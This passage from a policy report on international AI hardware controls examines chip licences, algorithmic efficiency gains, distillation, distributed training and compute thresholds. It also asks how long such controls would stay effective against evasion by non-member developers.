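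China has already shown how a foreign government might respond to a suspected backdoor. On 31 July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. According to TRT World, the regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking and claimed that American AI experts had revealed mature tracking and remote shutdown technology in Nvidia's chips. Nvidia denied the claim. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* notes that a summons is not usually a penalty under Chinese law.

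If an accord put licences in exported chips, Nvidia could no longer make that denial. Publishing the design would let buyers check that the chips had no hidden functions, but it would not reassure a government that objected to the licence itself. China would be especially unlikely to accept chips that a group of American allies could disable.

Customers elsewhere might turn to other suppliers. Nvidia has less to lose in China than it once did. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the company earned $2.4 billion there from less advanced chips in the three months to October 2026 and has told investors to expect nothing further. The greater risk is in countries that can still choose between American and Chinese suppliers. Ansari cites a model by Yoon and colleagues in which overly strict export controls speed up a rival's own chip development.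 Members could reduce the risk by offering licensed buyers something other suppliers could not, such as access to the best models, and by guaranteeing renewals for several years.

Governments might also turn the system against their own citizens. Ansari cites Sastry and colleagues, who warn that oppressive officials could misuse chip registries, and Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, who warn that central control of compute could deepen existing inequalities of power. Aarne and Petrie reply that their verification would reveal only what an owner chose to prove, and that an owner could refuse an illegal demand. That protection would be weak in a country without independent courts. Requiring several states to sign each rule would stop one government from imposing its politics on the others, but it would not help a newspaper or university whose own government refused it a licence. If national governments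 issued the licences, the accord would have to let users appeal to a court outside their own country, and some governments would probably refuse to join on those terms.

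## How long hardware controls could stay effective

Members could spend years negotiating treaty terms, and hardware controls would become somewhat less effective during that time. A limit on chips restrains a developer only while the forbidden work needs many chips and nearly all advanced chips come from member countries. Both conditions are weakening, though researchers can only roughly estimate how fast.

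### Falling compute needs

Developers keep finding ways to get the same results from less computation, through better training methods and better data. If efficiency improves by a factor *e* each year, then after *t* years:

compute needed = original compute ÷ e^t

If efficiency triples each year, a capability that today requires the example cluster of 10,000 H100s for a month would require about 370 H100s (10,000 ÷ 27) for a month in three years. If efficiency instead grows sixfold each year, it would require about 46 (10,000 ÷ 216).

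The factor of three comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues of models from 2012 to 2023. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two to six. More recent estimates tend to be higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares individual models that reached the same capability with less compute, and finds yearly gains of 2 to 400 times, with a median of about 10. It describes the method as "quite unreliable". MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) puts the gain between 2023 and 2025 at 16 to 60 times a year, including improvements made after the main training run. One reader who commented on the LessWrong copy called this an overestimate.

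Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects published estimates ranging from 1.1 to 300 times a year. It gives a best guess of 10, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50, and calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". Developers rarely publish how much compute they used, and some tune their models to do well on the tests researchers use to compare them.

Other evidence supports a lower figure. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that the largest gains appear only in large training runs. At 10^16 FLOP, efficiency may have improved only 20-fold over a decade, compared with the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues estimated. Epoch AI interprets the results as implying a gain of about 2.2 times a year for runs of 10^23 FLOP, but this is an extrapolation from experiments that stopped at 10^18.

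| Gain per year | Origin of the figure | H100s needed after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 times | Epoch AI's reading of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | About 900 |
| 3 times | Ho and colleagues | About 370 |
| 6 times | Top of the range in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* | About 46 |
| 10 times | Epoch AI's best guess | 10 |
| 16 times | Bottom of MIRI's range | 2 or 3 |

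At 60 times a year, the cluster needed after three years would be a twentieth of one chip, so a rate that high should not be extrapolated over three years. But even at the lowest rate in the table, the cluster would need only about 370 H100s, far below the roughly 10,000 at which satellite searches become unreliable. The dependence of the gains on scale helps inspectors less than it first appears to, because 370 H100s would still perform about 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP in 29 days, well into the range where the large gains are supposed to appear.

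The same formula shows how soon a frontier capability could fit in a data centre small enough to escape detection. The largest data centres held about 300,000 H100-equivalents in late 2025. A capability that needed all of them would need only 10,000 after about three years at a threefold annual gain, or after less than two years at a sixfold annual gain. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that newer chips would shrink the building further because each does more work.

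### Copying models and running them for longer

A developer can also save compute through distillation, in which a smaller model learns to imitate the answers of a large "teacher" model that somebody else has trained. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the compute. Three per cent of 10^25 FLOP would take the example cluster less than a day. DistilBERT was tiny by current standards, so the ratio may not hold for frontier models, but distillation would still save compute.

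Chip controls do little to stop a non-member from distilling a member's model, which means training another model on its answers. The non-member could question the model over the internet without owning the chips that trained it. CNAS's *Global Compute and National Security* (2025) reports a widespread belief that DeepSeek drew on OpenAI's know-how for R1, either through distillation or through informal conversations. Members could count the compute used to train the original model as well as the compute used to distil it. This would deal with a company that trains a large model, never releases it, and sells a smaller copy. Ansari attributes that scenario to Pistillo and Villalobos, who also note that fine-tuning, or further training for a particular purpose, typically takes less than 1% of the original compute. Regulators could hardly track every case of fine-tuning.

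Training thresholds also leave out the compute used to run models. A developer that trained a model on the example cluster for 29 days and ran it there for the rest of the year would use about 12 times as many chip-hours for running it as for training it. Those hours would not count toward the European threshold, but they can make the system more capable, because many models give better answers when they have more time to work through a problem.

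The boundary between training and running models is becoming less clear, because models often learn from answers they generate themselves. When Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2 this way, generating the answers took four times as much compute as updating the model, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). A rule that exempted running models could therefore miss four-fifths of the compute in such a training run. Ansari finds no comprehensive framework for governing such compute. An accord could count all of a developer's chip-hours, but it would then also cover every company that serves a popular model to the public.

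### Training spread over many sites

Searches for large data centres assume that a developer needs its chips in one place. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) describes two ways to train a model across several locations instead. In distributed training, a large company can spread one training run over several of its own data centres. In decentralised training, many participants pool their chips over the internet.

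Slow communication between sites used to make the second approach impractical. Epoch AI calculates that training a model like DeepSeek-V3 with ordinary methods would take about 5,000 years over home connections with upload speeds of 60 megabits per second. A method called DiLoCo, published in 2023, lets each site run up to 500 training steps between exchanges of results, which cuts traffic up to 500-fold with little loss of quality.

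Two recent papers show progress in distributed training. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) gives the connection speed that two data centres would need to keep their chips busy 95% of the time while training a model with 5 billion weights in one-second steps. Conventional training needs 198 gigabits per second, while the new method needs 3.3, or 0.84 if the sites compress their data. *Covenant-72B* (2026) reports a model with 72 billion weights trained over ordinary internet connections by volunteers who could join and leave freely. In standard tests, it was broadly competitive with centrally trained models of similar size.

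Models of that size are still far from the frontier. In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralised runs had used about a thousandth of the compute of the leading models. Decentralised runs were growing 20-fold each year and frontier runs fivefold, so the two would meet around mid-2031 if both trends held. Epoch AI doubts that they will meet this decade, because volunteers and small companies would struggle to gather enough chips. Spreading a run across eight sites instead of one is also equivalent to losing a third of the compute, and a naive extrapolation suggests that a run with 10,000 participants would need six times as much compute as one in a single data centre. With efficiency tripling each year, though, developers would offset that sixfold increase in about 20 months.

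Large companies have less need to spread out their chips. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a training run that would draw 10 gigawatts across a dozen sites, but Epoch AI expects developers to build single sites of several gigawatts first. Inspectors could see all of these sites, but would have difficulty adding up the compute from sites in several countries, each of which might fall below a threshold on its own.

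Simulations by Robi Rahman, summarised by MIRI, suggest that a well-funded developer could use distributed training to exceed every existing or proposed compute threshold without triggering the associated monitoring. To counter this, Rahman recommends chip tracking, whistleblower programmes and limits on unregistered hardware.

Distributed training requires at least as many chips, and usually more. A register that tracks each chip and a licence that each chip has to renew therefore remain useful. Caps on the connections between chips lose much more of their effectiveness. Ansari cites Al Ramiah and colleagues, who call the usefulness of networking limits "increasingly questionable" now that large-scale training can work with a hundredth of the bandwidth.

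### Revising the thresholds

Members could respond by changing the thresholds, but they would first have to decide what a threshold is for. To keep the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP covering the same capability, they would have to lower it to about 3.7 × 10^23 after three years if efficiency tripled each year. They would have to raise it if they wanted it to keep singling out the few leading developers. Compute for the largest models grows about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and at that rate the threshold would reach 1.25 × 10^27 after three years, more than 3,000 times the lower figure.

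A single compute threshold cannot serve both purposes, so an accord could use a high one, which rises with the frontier, for safety tests before deployment, and a lower one for reporting. Two of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare already have two levels, requiring licences from 10^25 FLOP and banning training above 10^27. The draft by Scher and colleagues bans training above 10^24 FLOP. If training efficiency rose threefold a year, a run of 10^24 FLOP would produce in about six years what a run of 10^27 produces now. If it rose sixfold a year, this would take about four years.

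Scher and colleagues expect training to become more efficient, and their draft lets members change the thresholds after it takes effect. Members may need to do so early. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. If training efficiency triples each year, a developer could have matched R1 by the spring of 2026 while staying within the limit of 10^24 FLOP.

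Lowering a threshold subjects more and more people who pose no danger to the controls. Ansari cites Puri, who warns that thresholds low enough to stop attacks with very small models would disrupt a great deal of academic and business work, and Jones, who notes that official updates lag behind the technology. Members could adopt a schedule that changes the thresholds every year unless they vote otherwise. The thresholds would then keep changing even if members deadlocked, but the schedule would have to assume a rate of progress, and any estimate of that rate could be off by a factor of several or more.

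### Chips from outside the accord

Treaty members can use access to chips as a reward only while buyers have no good alternative. China is the country most likely to provide one. CNAS puts the Chinese state's investment in its chip industry through one national fund at close to $100 billion.

Ansari cites differing assessments of the results. Shrivastava and Jash place Chinese manufacturing "generations behind" in key areas such as extreme-ultraviolet lithography, while Cheung reports that Chinese chips are approaching parity with recent Western designs. Both could be right, since a company may be able to design a competitive chip but not make it in large numbers. SMIC earns 5% of contract chipmaking revenue for all kinds of chip and TSMC earns 70%, which suggests that making chips in volume is harder than designing them.

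An importer would care about volume. The American deal with the UAE in May 2025 envisaged imports of 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, according to CNAS. At the end of 2025, Chinese companies owned roughly a million H100-equivalents in total, some of them imported. To replace Nvidia in that deal alone, China would have had to export at least half as much computing power each year as all its companies owned, even though those companies wanted more themselves.

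China could catch up with the allies' output of AI computing power within a decade. For illustration, if China's output started at 5% of the allies' and that ratio doubled each year, China would catch up in a little over four years. If the ratio grew by half each year, catching up would take more than seven years. The accord's leverage would weaken well before China caught up, because a country that wanted to leave would need only enough chips for itself.

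Hardware controls would also weaken unevenly. Countries that mainly run finished models could switch to substitute chips first, since running models needs less communication between chips and can be done on slower ones. Buyers who want to train frontier models would have to wait longer for a substitute, but efficiency gains would shorten the wait. If efficiency triples each year, a developer whose chips offer a third of a competitor's computing power reaches a given capability about a year after the competitor.

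In practice, the allies' controls stay effective as long as non-members cannot meet a country's yearly demand at a similar overall cost without leaving their own developers short. Ansari outlines two scenarios for when manufacturing will no longer be concentrated enough to make hardware controls possible, one around 2032 and the other around 2036. The earlier date assumes that distributed training matures and that countries under export controls build their own advanced chip factories.

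### Whether new chips would arrive in time

Aarne and colleagues expect on-chip mechanisms to need 18 months to four years of development, followed by four years for the new chips to spread widely enough. The second period could be shorter if the world's computing power keeps growing quickly. If total compute grows by a factor *g* each year and every added chip has the new features, then, ignoring chips that owners retire:

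share of compute with the features after t years = 1 − 1 ÷ g^t

If the total doubled each year, the new chips would provide 90% of it after 3.3 years. If it tripled each year, as Nvidia's yearly shipments nearly did in 2025, they would reach that share after 2.1 years. The table compares the estimates with Ansari's two dates, assuming that work starts in January 2027.

| Development | Spread | Chips widespread by | If the period ends around 2032 | If it ends around 2036 |
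|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 4 years | Mid-2032 | No margin | 3 to 4 years to spare |
| 4 years | 4 years | Early 2035 | 3 years late | 1 year to spare |
| 18 months | 2.1 years | Mid-2030 | 1 to 2 years to spare | 5 to 6 years to spare |
| 4 years | 2.1 years | Early 2033 | 1 year late | 3 years to spare |

Fast replacement could therefore save about 1.9 years, just under half of the four years between Ansari's scenarios. This estimate assumes that every major designer adopts the features at the same time. A designer that held out could sell chips without the features to customers who disliked them.

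Old chips without built-in controls would keep running, and better training methods would make each of them more useful. If the stock of chips doubles every year, each year of delay in adding the controls doubles the number of chips without them. Firmware licences could cover only some of these chips.

Ansari concludes that governments should pay for the research now but should not pass laws that depend on mechanisms nobody has built. Such a law would be unenforceable and would damage the regulator's credibility.

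### What members could still achieve

Controls on large clusters could still be worthwhile. The developers of the most capable systems need enormous amounts of compute, and CNAS argues that efficiency gains like DeepSeek's have not changed that. If frontier training runs keep growing fivefold each year, in three years they will use 125 times as much compute as they do now. A hidden cluster of 10,000 chips would fall further behind each year. Inspectors could therefore expect to find the first developer of a new capability, who would be working in a very large and visible data centre.

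The reply is weaker for capabilities that are dangerous in themselves. A model that can help someone build a biological weapon remains dangerous when better models appear. An accord can only delay the spread of such capabilities, and the formula gives a rough estimate of the delay. Suppose a capability first appears in a run of 10^26 FLOP, and members can keep everyone else below 10^24. Others would reach it after about four years at a threefold annual gain, two and a half at a sixfold gain, and two at a tenfold gain. Distillation could shorten all of these. Two years may be enough to repair vulnerable software or stockpile vaccines, but only if governments use the time.

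Restrictions on large training runs might also slow efficiency gains. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reviewed past advances and found that developers needed a lot of compute to discover and test the most important ones. If limits on compute cut the yearly gain from threefold to twofold, a developer would need 1,250 H100s after three years to replace the example cluster, instead of 370. That would still be too few for satellites to find reliably. The effect is uncertain, because much recent progress seems to come from better data. Epoch AI observes that capabilities improved over a year in which training compute hardly grew.

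Fixed compute thresholds and searches for undeclared sites would stop being effective first, perhaps within two or three years for any given capability. Caps on links between chips are already becoming less effective. Treaty members could keep using chip access as a reward into the early 2030s, and for longer with buyers who want to train frontier models.

Hardware rules that apply closest to the factory should last longest. Koopmanschap and Barten find that tracking chips from production remains workable no matter how few chips a violation requires, because the count begins before anyone can hide them. A secret chip factory may become feasible as the necessary chips get simpler, but it would still be larger and easier to find than a secret data centre with the same purpose. They also suggest tracking chipmaking machines. All of this depends on the main suppliers staying in the treaty. Duties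 on developers to test their models and protect them from theft would not expire in the same way if members defined them by what a model can do rather than by how many chips it took to train.

The abstract of *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) lists three developments that could end governments' ability to restrain AI: the spread of hardware, continued progress in algorithms, and the release of catastrophically dangerous models. Barnett argues that governments may be unable to tell when they have passed the point of no return, and should therefore act early, while the burden is small. According to MIRI's summary, his first steps include tracking existing and newly made chips, developing verification technology, and sharing information between the United States and China. The case for early action is strongest for the chip register. If members start one in 2027, they can record that year's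 chips as they leave the factory, but if they wait until 2030, they will have to reconstruct three more years of sales from company records. By then, a few hundred missing chips may matter as much as 10,000 do today.
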